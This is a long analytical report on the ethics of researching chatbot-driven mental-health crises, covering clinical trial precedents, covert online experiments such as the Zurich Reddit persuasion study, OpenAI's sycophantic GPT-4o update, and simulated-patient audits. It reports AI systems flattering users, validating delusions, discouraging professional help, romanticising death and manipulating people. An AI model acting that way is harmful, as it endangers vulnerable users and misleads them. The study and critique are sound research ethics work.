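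The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two sessions lasting 45 to 60 minutes. In one, a therapist taught five skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for suicidal people. The skills included noticing an emotion and acting against the urge that comes with it. In the other, the therapist listened sympathetically and led a relaxation exercise. The team chose relaxation partly because it was likely to relieve distress immediately, so both groups got something that might help.

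Participants gave consent twice, once by telephone and again in person, when they could ask more questions. Staff followed a written protocol for assessing suicide risk, and everyone received a list of mental-health services. Researchers telephoned them after one, four and twelve weeks. Participants could earn up to $45. An independent safety board met twice a year, and both the University of Washington's review board and the National Institute of Mental Health approved the study.

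The trial's rule for stopping early looks weak. It would have ended the trial if a majority of participants in either group became significantly and reliably more suicidal. With about 46 people in each group, about 24 would have had to get worse before the rule applied. The board could presumably have raised concerns sooner, but a committee reviewing a chatbot trial should want a much lower threshold.

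Recruiting participants was harder than getting approval. Of 761 people who enquired, 298 completed the telephone screening, 129 qualified, 93 came to the session and 70 were still answering calls at twelve weeks. The researchers first required a year without treatment, but cut this to a month because so few people qualified. The study took two years and fell short of the 106 participants they wanted, even with a radio campaign and only one session to attend.

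### Chatbots as treatment

The best-known trial of a therapeutic chatbot excluded the people in most danger, as is common. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College published it in 2025. They tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts, on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Over that time, depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it, on a scale from 0 to 27.

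Participants talked to Therabot for about six hours on average, more than twice as long as people used ChatGPT in the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial. They were also patients talking about their own problems. The Therabot trial came closer to crisis conditions in length and emotional content than the experiments on ordinary users did.

But the team screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, so the trial provides little evidence about people like Raine or Michael Lines. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in when needed, so the results are for a supervised chatbot. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, which fits Nugent's point that screening at the start doesn't keep suicidal thoughts out of a trial. They also contacted participants 13 times to correct something unsuitable that Therabot had written.

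People with psychosis have taken part in trials of a related treatment. In AVATAR therapy, a patient who hears voices helps to design a computer-animated face for the voice that distresses them most. The therapist speaks through the face, at first repeating the hostile things the voice says, while the patient practises answering back. A British trial published in 2024 randomly assigned 345 people with psychosis to a short version, a longer one or usual care. Ethics committees approved the therapy despite the insults because they are part of a treatment that the researchers expect to help, and the therapist can stop at once.

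### Provoking psychosis with ketamine

Some researchers have brought on symptoms in people who had no prospect of benefiting. In 1994 John Krystal and his colleagues at Yale gave healthy volunteers low doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic, and reported short-lived effects that resembled symptoms of schizophrenia, including odd perceptions, disordered thinking and emotional withdrawal. Such experiments helped scientists work out which chemical signals in the brain go wrong in psychosis. Other teams gave ketamine to people with schizophrenia, and some of their symptoms briefly came back or grew worse.

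The safety record is good for healthy volunteers. Perry and colleagues reported in 2007 on 450 people who received 833 infusions at Yale. Nine of them (2%) had a troubling mental reaction that the team attributed to the drug. All but one of these reactions ended with the test session, and the last faded within four days. This record is partly because researchers interview volunteers carefully, exclude those with a personal or family history of psychosis, and keep medical staff beside them until the drug wears off.

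Studies with patients met much more opposition. In the late 1990s journalists and patients' advocates attacked them, and critics charged that some consent forms had not stated plainly that the drug was expected to cause psychotic symptoms. In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, called for special scrutiny of research designed to provoke symptoms in people with mental disorders. Defenders could reply that the effects were brief and that follow-ups had found no lasting damage. That answers the worry about injury, but not the complaint that researchers had temporarily made sick people sicker for somebody else's benefit, perhaps without clearly warning them.

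Consent is harder in psychosis research than in suicide research. According to Nugent and colleagues, a person giving consent must be able to express a choice, understand the facts, reason with them, and appreciate how they apply to their own situation. Many people with psychosis can do all of this. But someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission might understand a consent form's warning about false beliefs and still be unable to see that it applies to him.

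Ketamine is also a poor guide to how long a chatbot's effects would last. A doctor knows roughly when the drug will leave the body, and the symptoms normally end when it does. Nobody knows how long a delusion would last if a month of conversation had helped to create it. It might persist after the person closed the program, since Allan Brooks spent much of his time away from the keyboard acting on what he had come to believe.

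### Provoking suspicion in virtual reality

Virtual reality allows a gentler kind of provocation. In 2008 Daniel Freeman and his colleagues in London put 200 members of the public on a virtual underground train with computer-generated passengers who behaved neutrally. A substantial minority still had suspicious thoughts about the passengers, for instance that somebody was hostile or trying to upset them. Because the passengers were neutral, the suspicion must have come from the participants, and the researchers could study who was prone to it.

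Wim Veling and his colleagues in the Netherlands later used the method to test whether social stress causes paranoia in people who were ill or at risk. Their 2016 experiment included 55 patients with a recent psychotic disorder and 20 people at very high risk of one, as well as patients' siblings and healthy volunteers. Everyone visited a virtual bar five times, and the researchers varied how crowded it was, how hostile the other customers looked and whether they shared the participant's ethnicity. More stressful versions produced more paranoia, particularly in the people most liable to psychosis.

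Lyn Ellett and her colleagues (2008) used a real street instead of a headset. They randomly assigned 30 patients with persecutory delusions to either a walk along a busy street in Camberwell, south London, or a relaxation exercise. The walkers came back more anxious and thought worse of other people. The researchers had good reason to expect something like this, so they were assigning ill people to a condition that would probably make them feel worse. However, the walk was short and an ordinary part of life for people who lived nearby.

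All these experiments measure passing states, such as a moment's suspicion of a stranger in a virtual bar. A study of chatbot crises would need to explain how such suspicion develops into a delusion.

### Virtual suicide

The hardest precedent comes from Florida State University, where Joseph Franklin and his colleagues built virtual scenes in which participants could choose a suicidal act or a safe alternative. They wanted an outcome they could change experimentally, because trying to cause a real suicidal act would be unethical. In one experiment, stress alone did not lead more people to choose the virtual suicidal act, but the prospect of avoiding stress did.

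In *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide*, Huang, Funsch and colleagues (2021) followed up participants to see whether the scenes had harmed them. Franklin, who invented the method, was a co-author and so helped judge its safety. The university's review board approved both studies.

In the first, 118 students went through two scenes. The researchers had recruited 62 of them because they had at some time thought of killing themselves or, in 11 cases, attempted it. All 118 gave written consent. The session ended with a pleasant scene meant to lift their mood, a suicide risk assessment by trained staff, and a debriefing by the researchers. A month later, 106 came back. Two of the 56 returning students with a suicidal history had seriously considered suicide since the session, and nobody had made a plan or an attempt. Average agitation and self-criticism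 had fallen.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every participant saw the suicide scenes, so nobody knows how they would have fared without them. The two questionnaires also can't show that suicidal thinking declined. At the first visit, students reported whether they had ever seriously considered suicide, and at the second, whether they had considered it in the past month, so the figure was almost certain to drop.

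The second study had a proper comparison group. In 2017 the team had randomly assigned 287 students, not selected for any suicidal history, to suicide scenes or neutral ones. This time the suicide scenes offered no safe alternative, although the researchers reminded participants that they could stop. Nearly two years later, 159 (55%) answered a survey. Four of 79 in the suicide group had seriously considered suicide since the experiment, compared with two of 80 in the neutral group. No one in either group had attempted it.

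A difference of four to two could easily be due to chance, but the study is too small to be very reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points fewer people with suicidal thoughts to about 8 points more. Huang and colleagues say they could have detected only medium or large effects on such outcomes. Staff also could not reach seven of the twelve people whose survey answers called for a risk assessment by telephone.

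Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is ethical on utilitarian grounds, because its risks seem low and its potential benefits large. Those benefits depend on how closely a choice made in virtual reality relates to actual suicide. They report that the same traits, such as a history of suicidal thoughts, predict both, but call the approximation imperfect. One difference is that participants know they will take off the headset and go home.

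### Expected help and expected harm

Committees accept grave outcomes in a study much more readily when the researchers are trying to prevent them. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* (Hofstra, Elfeddali and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial whose main outcome was the number of suicides in a Dutch province of 2.5 million people. The researchers introduced a new prevention programme in one part of the province after another and compared areas that had it with those still waiting. They called this the most ethical design because they expected the programme to help and every area would eventually receive it. It would be deeply unethical to run a trial with the same outcome measure on a chatbot that the researchers expected to cause suicides.

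A study can be acceptable even when researchers expect it to cause harm, as the ketamine infusions and the walk through Camberwell show. But in those studies the harm was mild or brief, and the researchers had good grounds for thinking that it would end. Deliberately deepening a delusion meets neither condition, and it offers the participant no benefit. Nugent and colleagues compare suicide research with early cancer trials, in which many participants die and nobody blames the research. That comparison works for treatment trials, where the danger comes from the illness, but not for experiments in which the intervention itself may cause the harm.

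Sometimes nobody knows which group will do better, so the distinction between help and harm can't settle whether an experiment is acceptable. Nock's team follows people after a hospital stay for high suicide risk and asks them about that risk through a phone app. When someone's rating reaches 8 out of 10, staff step in. The team is now studying whether a telephone call from a person or an automated response, such as a chatbot, works better at that moment. The automated response arrives at once, while the call, which most people would guess works better, may take 20 minutes and may reach participants at work or in school who can't talk.

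That is a case of equipoise. In the usual account, which the philosopher Benjamin Freedman gave in 1987, the experts as a group must be undecided, so a trial can be ethical even if an individual researcher has a hunch about which option is better. Neither group in Nock's study gets something known to be worse, and both get a response.

Such a study can be dangerous even when there is equipoise. Participants in Nock's research have attempted suicide, and some have died. He once suspended his work because there was no agreement on when researchers should intervene, and he helped bring together lawyers, committee members, clinicians and people who had been suicidal to write guidelines. People still disagree about when to intervene. Some clinicians would do so at a threshold of 5, while some researchers never would because intervening changes the behaviour they are trying to observe. Nock intervenes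 even though it weakens his data. His team also tells participants that it is not an emergency service and cannot promise to reach them.

It is tempting to claim equipoise for an experiment with a sycophantic chatbot, since nobody has proved that sycophancy causes crises. But not knowing whether something is harmful is different from not knowing which of two things is worse. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that chatbot A raises a participant's risk of a crisis by an amount $a$, compared with chatbot B, and a probability $1-p$ that it lowers the risk by $b$. The expected change in risk from getting A is

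$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

For the call and the chatbot in Nock's study, $a$ and $b$ could both be large, and the two terms may roughly cancel out. If A is instead a chatbot that endorses whatever a person with early delusions believes, $b$ is close to zero, because it is hard to think of a way the chatbot would protect him. The expected change is then positive, however small or uncertain $p$ is.

The balance of risks and benefits could be different for someone who is suicidal but not deluded. Warm agreement from a chatbot might confirm her hopelessness, or it might be her only comfort that night. A chatbot that argues with her might feel like another rejection. Experts could honestly disagree about which is safer. A committee might therefore approve a closely supervised study that compares a warm chatbot with one that challenges suicidal participants more, but still refuse to let either chatbot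 endorse a delusion.

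## What happened when people were experimented on without their consent?

The volunteers in the suicide and psychosis experiments at least knew they were in a study. In four other cases, researchers or companies changed what people read online, or how a chatbot treated them, without clearly telling them about the test. Consent rules exist to prevent this, but apparently no ethics committee with the power to reject the tests weighed the risks of any of them beforehand.

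### AI accounts on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who changes her mind awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded her. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they did it.

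Software randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the AI models were given only the post. For a personalised reply, they were also given another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the models wrote 16 candidates, another model chose the best, and one of the team's accounts posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

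Some accounts claimed invented identities, which the forum's moderators said included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

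Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary members' comments. The true gap between the AI and ordinary members may be smaller, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were still there. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the AI's failures would be missing from the data. The team also randomised only among the three kinds of AI reply, so the 3% does not come from a true control group. Profiling, perhaps the most intrusive step, made no detectable difference compared with the generic replies.

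According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university describes only advice that was not legally binding. It told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee considered the study in April 2024, and the university says the lead researcher left that September and began the experiment only afterwards. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the team switched to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

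### Was the secrecy necessary?

The researchers argued that they could not have warned people. Somebody planting AI propaganda on a forum would not announce it, so the researchers wanted to see how unsuspecting people respond. They added that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content. They said the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

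Members ask strangers to argue with them, but they expect those strangers to be people. If someone writes that she was raped and explains what she learned from it, her experience is a reason to believe her, and readers cannot check it. In this experiment, the experience was invented. Checking each comment could not solve that problem or reveal who was reading and what they had been through. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that one comment also argued that the "controlled demolition" theory of the September 11 attacks had some merit, although the researchers had said that no comment advocated a harmful position.

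Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, also saw harm to the forum itself, because its members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. An ethics committee that adds up the risks to each participant could easily miss this harm.

Other methods could have answered part of the question. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This deceived no one, but it couldn't show whether the original poster would have changed her mind. A later experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), exposed people to hidden persuasion for much longer than a few replies on Reddit. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.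 The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

These results need not conflict with the Reddit experiment. The Reddit posters didn't know who was arguing with them, but they had asked for an argument, so their situation was closer to Kalla's open conversation. Kalla's result is also weak evidence about crisis cases, because an economic policy may seldom come up when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, whereas Allan Brooks returned to his theory for hours at a time and ChatGPT agreed with him.

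The Zurich team told the moderators about the experiment after it ended and offered to debrief the forum. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told members themselves on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities, but it called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

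The university opened an internal investigation, and Swissinfo reports that Dominika Blonski, the canton's data-protection commissioner, was concerned about the profiling. Neither seems to have published findings.

### Koko and young people in distress

Koko, an American non-profit, offers mental-health support on social media. In August and September 2022 it ran an experiment on people aged 18 to 25 whose words on Discord, Facebook Messenger, Telegram or Tumblr had suggested a crisis. Koko's software directed them to a chatbot and randomly assigned them either the usual advice to call a crisis line or an "enhanced" exercise lasting about a minute. Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) relays the original report by the news site Motherboard.

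Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, ran the study with psychologists, including a professor at Stony Brook University. They reported in a preprint that the exercise made people more likely to use crisis resources. Malwarebytes describes the exercise as powered by AI, but one minute of guided support is very different from the months of open conversation in Adam Raine's case.

The dispute was mostly about consent. Users saw a privacy policy and terms of service that mentioned research. Critics objected that someone in distress who clicks past a legal document has not agreed to an experiment. Morris replied that asking for consent might have driven away people who needed help. Stony Brook's review board had reportedly decided that the project was not human subjects research, presumably because the university's researchers worked with anonymous data. If so, the board never had to decide whether the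 risks were reasonable.

The experiment is easier to defend than its consent procedure. Both responses were meant to help, and it was reasonable to ask which worked better. Morris's worry is also plausible, since a long consent form is a bad first thing to show someone thinking about suicide. But Koko could have shown everyone the crisis line first, then explained in two sentences that it was comparing ways to help and that people could decline. US rules allow some emergency medicine trials on patients who cannot consent, but researchers must first consult the community and publicise their plans.

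### A week of altered news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the other group did the reverse. The largest change was about one word in a thousand.

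The researchers argued that even such a small effect would matter across all of Facebook's users. But they had measured it by counting words, so they couldn't tell whether people felt worse or had only matched their friends' tone. An average change of one word in a thousand also doesn't show how users with depression reacted.

A Facebook data scientist wrote the paper with two researchers linked to Cornell. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had used only the results. For consent, the paper relied on the data policy that all users accept when they join. The paper caused an outcry when it was published in 2014. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, then published an expression of concern about consent but did not retract the paper. Facebook introduced an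 internal review process for its research later that year.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. No university or research paper was involved. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

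Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product, on its own users. The small number of people who got the new version seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

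A larger A/B test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. People tend to reward flattery, so the measure of success rose as the problem got worse.

Small tests also miss rare harm, even when they measure the right thing. As a hypothetical example, an update might cause one additional crisis a week for every 100,000 users. The company should then expect half a case a week in a test on 50,000 people, which nobody would notice, but 5,000 a week among 500 million people. Nobody has established whether the real update caused any crises in the few days it was available.

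OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned, "in some cases", to try new versions first on people who had opted in. Of these measures, opt-in testing would come closest to informed consent, although people who volunteer to test new software are probably not the ones most at risk from it.

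### A release to everyone and a comparison

The r/ChangeMyView moderators revealed the Zurich experiment the day after OpenAI finished releasing its ChatGPT update. The Zurich team had replied to about a thousand posts, and a researcher had read every reply. OpenAI's update put far more people at risk with less outside scrutiny, since it could reach hundreds of millions of people and no outside body had to approve it. The two episodes are not morally equivalent, because ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to a machine and OpenAI did not set out to deceive them.

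The same imbalance would affect a study of the update itself. A federally funded American university would need ethics review to give the new version to 200 people and the old one to another 200, then compare their moods. OpenAI could give the new version to everyone without that review. The university's study would expose fewer people and teach the public more, but only the university would be doing research as the Common Rule defines it. The size of the risk does not affect whether a company's product needs ethics review.

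Many people seem to think it is worse to compare two policies in an experiment than to simply adopt one of them. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting a tube into a vein, and can either print the precautions on their badges or put up a poster. People often approved of either policy for all patients, but disapproved of randomly assigning patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

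Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that this result came from a statistical mistake. Let $A$ and $B$ be the ratings that one person gives the two policies, and let $E$ again mean "the average of". Then

$$E[\min(A,B)] \le \min\big(E[A],\,E[B]\big)$$

Suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. An experiment comparing the two would include the policy each person dislikes, so everyone might rate it 1. Each person would be rating the experiment the same as the policy they dislike, but its average would be well below 3, so people would seem to object to experiments. When Dietvorst and colleagues compared the experiment with each person's less favoured policy instead, the aversion disappeared in all seven of the original scenarios they tested.

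Meyer's group responded with five preregistered studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), quoted in *Is randomization repugnant?*, concluded that people often disapprove of an experiment even when they approve of everything in it. The aversion is probably real, but averages can exaggerate how common it is.

It does not explain the anger on Reddit. Hardly anyone there would have accepted a plan to have AI accounts pose as rape survivors in every discussion, so members were objecting to the treatment itself, randomised or not. It better explains the reaction to Facebook's study, because users already accepted an algorithm that chose which posts they saw, and many objected only when they learned the company had varied it to see what would happen.

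Some objections to experiments may also be reasonable. A person who hears that a hospital is testing two methods learns that the hospital doesn't know which is better, and may wonder whether she will get the worse one. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website for researchers who run trials in ordinary medical care, suggests openly admitting this uncertainty to patients and asking them to help resolve it.

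### Should product tests face ethics review?

The first reason for review is the company's conflict of interest. OpenAI decided for itself whether its testers' doubts mattered, and the evidence against those doubts was that customers liked the product. An independent committee could have asked whether the test would detect harm to people who enjoyed using the new version. Users cannot easily protect themselves, because they do not know which version they have or what has changed.

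The main argument against review is that it might discourage companies from testing at all. Large technology companies run thousands of experiments a year, most of them on matters such as the wording of a button, and no committee could examine each one carefully. If only randomised tests needed approval, a company could skip the test and release its preferred version to everyone. Companies could also keep their results secret, since publishing its study brought Facebook mostly trouble. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that businesses, schools, hospitals and governments often have an ethical duty to experiment, because otherwise they impose policies on people without knowing the effects.

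Meyer's argument is persuasive for a hospital choosing between a badge and a poster. It is weaker when a company has reason to suspect that one version is harmful, or when the test measures only what the company wants to know. A company with a duty to find out whether its chatbot harms people has to measure harm, which OpenAI's A/B test did not do.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study on Reddit unethical. They also want more experiments on technology platforms, and they defend research that is done openly and serves the public. Without it, almost no one except the companies could learn what their products do to users.

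The Common Rule still does not cover most privately funded product tests. In 2019, US senators proposed closing part of this gap with the DETOUR Act, which would have required the largest online platforms to get informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments, and to have an independent board review such research. Congress did not pass it. Even under the bill, a company could apparently have avoided the consent requirement by giving everyone the same untested change.

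A better rule would depend on what the company is changing, not on whether it runs an A/B test. New wording for a button would need no review, but a change likely to affect how a chatbot responds to distress, delusion or dependence would need an independent check before it reached most users. But companies do not always know which changes these are. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and each of its components had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

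## What can be learned without exposing anyone to a harmful chatbot?

The tests on Reddit, Koko, Facebook and ChatGPT all changed what people read, and some of those people may have been vulnerable. Researchers can study chatbot crises without taking that risk. They can have a second AI play the vulnerable user, model mathematically how a belief might grow in conversation, or examine breakdowns that have already happened. These methods avoid the main ethical objection to the direct experiment because no volunteer has to spend a month with a sycophantic chatbot. But without volunteers, researchers lose the most direct way to find out what the chatbot does to a person.

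### Simulated patients

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person in conversation with the chatbot under test. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test nine chatbots from five companies. Psychiatrists on the team described five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which here means a fear of abandonment. They also described six things such a person might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a belief, permission to do something risky, or a companion to depend on. Pairing each vulnerability with each want produced 30 imaginary patients.

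In the system, called SIM-VAIL, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each patient three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if Claude judged that the chatbot had failed. Anthropic models then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest with simulated patients with psychosis or mania and lowest with those with OCD. They rose as conversations went on, fastest in psychosis and mania. Simulated healthy people who wanted the same six things got safer replies. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, although xAI's Grok was an exception.

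Weilnhammer and colleagues think the danger often comes from ordinary supportive behavior that worsens a problem the user already has. Agreement does most people little harm, but it can confirm the suspicions of someone who already sees hidden meanings everywhere. Warmth can deepen the dependence of someone who fears abandonment. Testing only for openly harmful sentences would miss this, because each reply may seem kind when read alone.

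Researchers can rerun a simulated conversation from any point, so simulation can also supply the missing $Y(0)$, which they can't observe in people. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and let both versions continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning in the calmer version, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. So one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely, at least with this simulated patient.

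The rise in scores over a conversation is harder to interpret, because the researchers instructed Claude to stay in character but also to plan messages likely to draw out a failure. The chatbots may have become less careful over ten exchanges, or the patient may have pushed harder. Real users sometimes push too, but few are trying to make the chatbot fail.

Another worry is whether AI models are reliable judges. Twenty-seven clinicians checked a sample of the automated scores, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the AI judge's. Clinicians often disagreed with each other too, with a correlation of only 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The AI judge is therefore about as good as one more clinician.

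Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got the best score of the nine chatbots, 1.02 (lower is better), in an audit where Claude models simulated the patients and did the scoring. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That was still better than the runner-up's 3.02, but the runner-up's score came from the original audit, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

### Eighteen real cases, rewritten 120 times each

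For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues at MIT collected 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to write 120 variations on each case by changing the person's age, gender, income and circumstances, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 also wrote everything the imaginary user would say, following clinical accounts of how each condition worsens in stages.

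The researchers gave these messages to four language models and had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely. It rated 53% of the replies as improving the situation and 37% as worsening it. On average, it rated 87% of GPT-5's replies as improving the situation, compared with 26% for Euryale, a modified model that people use for role-play and companionship.

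The models mostly did worse with early warning signs than with obvious crises. GPT-5's replies were helpful 76% of the time at the first stage of an illness and 93% of the time at the fourth. A chatbot that becomes careful only once someone is clearly in danger may already have spent weeks encouraging them.

A serious flaw in the method is that GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, so the imaginary person could not respond to anything the chatbot said. In one script, a little girl called Mia starts by asking the chatbot whether it likes puppies. She is later late for ballet because she prefers its company, and by the end she is threatening to smash her iPad if it doesn't come back. Mia would have made that threat even if the chatbot had told her at the start to talk to her mother and a real child would have done so.

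"Worsened" is therefore GPT-5-mini's rating of a reply, not a measured change in a person, even a simulated one. The model was also given a summary of each scenario, including the bad outcome to expect, which may have made its ratings harsher. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, described the work as a first step in the absence of better data and good human studies.

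SIM-VAIL conversations stop at ten exchanges, whereas a lawsuit that Wong also mentions alleges that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours.

### Testing the products people use

Both teams tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use. Ordinary customers get the same model, but the company adds hidden instructions, memory of earlier chats and any safety filters. These additions could make the chatbot safer or more dangerous.

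Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested finished products instead. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between public chatbots and six simulated people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly person. The simulated user had suicidal thoughts in every conversation and a suicide plan in half of them.

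The two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, such as discouraging professional help or romanticising death. General chatbots averaged 5.0, with GPT-5.5 at 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.4, but Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about the same as the least harmful companion. The companion average depends partly on which characters the researchers chose, since one of the three from Character.AI was a deliberately hostile "Bully Cheerleader". Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, and an OpenAI model then applied them to the transcripts.

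A company that tests only the bare model could miss problems like these. The results also make it harder to generalize about chatbots, because a lonely teenager's risk may depend heavily on which one she downloads.

### The forbidden pairing

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated something close to the experiment that ethics committees would be most reluctant to approve. They studied what leads people to treat a chatbot as if it had a mind, for example by asking what it thinks or confiding a secret. In some conversations, they instructed the chatbot to put users' comfort first, go along with them, and not direct them to other people or professional help. Some of the opening messages came from users in distress. The researchers write that in a study of people they "could not pair a distressed person with such an assistant".

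Across 23,400 simulated conversations, the sycophantic instructions had almost no effect on the users. The share of user messages that treated the chatbot as having a mind rose by 1 percentage point, while the share of chatbot messages that claimed thoughts or feelings rose by 15 points.

Yan and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that sycophancy is harmless. Their results varied greatly with the model that played the user. When they described the user as anxious about relationships, she treated the chatbot as having a mind 24 points more often if Claude Haiku 5.5 played her, but only 1.6 points more often if GPT-6.1 Sol did. These figures are too far apart for both to be accurate for real people, so at least one must be badly wrong.

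Yan and colleagues also cite a study by Cohen and colleagues that ran a similar experiment on simulated users and on people. The chatbot's characteristics mattered much more to the people than to the simulated users. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is consistent with this, because participants with friendlier chatbots did become slightly more inclined to think that AI is conscious.

In the transcripts that the researchers read, chatbots with the sycophantic instructions usually still gave suicidal users a crisis line or suggested people they could turn to. This finding is more trustworthy because it concerns only the chatbots, which the simulation was built to test.

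### Do simulated users behave like people?

In the DeepMind manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations about public policy with simulated participants, which allows a direct comparison with real ones. When they told the model to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When they gave it only a goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%.

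Simulation ranked the conditions correctly, but its estimates of how often real users meet manipulation were off by a factor of two or more. In both simulated and real conversations, instructing the model to manipulate roughly tripled the rate. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that simulated participants converse differently from real ones. The instructions may also explain some of the gap, since the team could make the model more adversarial when no person was involved.

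In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied how people react when a chatbot challenges or endorses something they believe, the kind of reaction that matters most for sycophancy. Huang took 1,777 conversations where this had happened from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and compared each person's next message with one that a language model wrote in the person's place.

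Real users objected to 20.5% of the chatbot's challenges to their opinions and 8.2% of its endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna objected to 27.1% of each. Luna's objections seemed to depend less on whether the chatbot agreed with "its" opinion than on whether the opinion was correct. When the chatbot endorsed a position that another AI judged wrong, real users objected 12% of the time and Luna 58% of the time.

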